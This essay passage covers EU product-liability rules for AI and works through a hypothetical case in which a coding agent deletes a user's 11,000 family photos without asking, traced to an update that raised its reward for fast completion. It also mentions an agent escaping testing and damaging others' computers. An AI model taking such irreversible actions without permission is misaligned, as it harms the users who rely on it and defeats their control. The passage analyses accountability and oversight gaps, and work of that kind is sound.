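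EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and Januschewsky reports that the law was published on 27 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive itself and has to use the old national law, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

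How the rules will work in practice is uncertain even in countries that met the deadline. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that the courts will have to decide when a software fault justifies compensation.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because product liability generally requires that a product has been put on the market, and an agent that escapes from a test and damages someone else's computer may never have been.

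### From a deleted folder to a signature

Suppose a woman in Hamburg buys the coding agent for a hobby project in January 2027. On 9 March she asks it to free some disk space, and it deletes 11,000 family photographs without asking. She has no backup. The company first responds by pointing out that in January she ticked a box allowing the agent to change files.

The investigators start with the action log, which shows that version 412 ran the command without asking. They then give stored versions of the agent the same task, 50 times each, in an isolated copy of her folders. Version 412 asks before deleting in only 19 runs, while the reference version, 350, asks in all 50.

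To find which of the 62 updates between the two changed the behaviour, the investigators test a version halfway between, see which half contains the change and repeat. This takes about six steps. Version 396 asks in 48 runs and version 397 in 21, so the change came with the update to version 397. This method works only because the behaviour changed suddenly. If the decline had been gradual, they would have had to divide the responsibility among many updates.

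The release record for version 397 shows that a developer raised the reward for finishing quickly from 0.10 to 0.12. Three earlier updates had raised it from 0.04 to 0.10. Software approved all four updates because the rules allowed an increase of up to 0.02 per update and set no limit on the total. Version 397 also passed 20 deletion tests, but they all used shared folders, where the agent still asked before deleting.

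The release manager signed the envelope on 4 January and is therefore the approver of an update that no person looked at. A note in the file shows that the head of the red team asked for a limit on the total increase, and that the manager refused because it would slow releases. The developer followed the rules, but the manager had a specific warning and the power to act on it, so it is fair to blame the manager. Without the warning, the manager would still have to explain the decision and put it right, but would deserve less blame.

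The investigators also ask why nobody stopped the agent sooner. On Saturday 6 March, an alarm showed that more users than usual were restoring deleted files. The engineer on duty saw it, but the company required the operations manager's permission to stop the agent, and that manager was on holiday without a deputy. The engineer had no authority to act on the alarm, so the fault lies with whoever wrote that rule.

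The woman's ticked box is weak grounds for blaming her. She gave her permission when the agent still asked before deleting, and nobody told her that this had changed. Blaming her would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

If the agent first reached the market after 8 December 2026, she can claim under the new German law without proving that anyone was careless. The company would have to pay for damage to her private data, but compensation for her distress depends on national rules about non-material losses. A court could order the company to disclose its records. Under the directive, the court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence.

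That presumption discourages companies from destroying records, but it can't make people write down their doubts. The note from the head of the red team helps the woman's lawyers as well as the investigators, so a cautious company might tell its staff to raise such concerns only by phone. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries even messages to in-house lawyers aren't protected from disclosure. The company can counter the temptation to keep concerns off the record by refusing to approve any envelope without a written list of objections and the reply to each. The list protects both the people who raised the objections and any manager who answered them well.

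Before the agent learns again, the safety lead should require a limit on the total change in the reward, deletion tests in private folders, and authority for the engineer on duty to stop the agent without anyone else's approval. The release manager shouldn't make this decision, because a quick restart would make the original approval look more reasonable.
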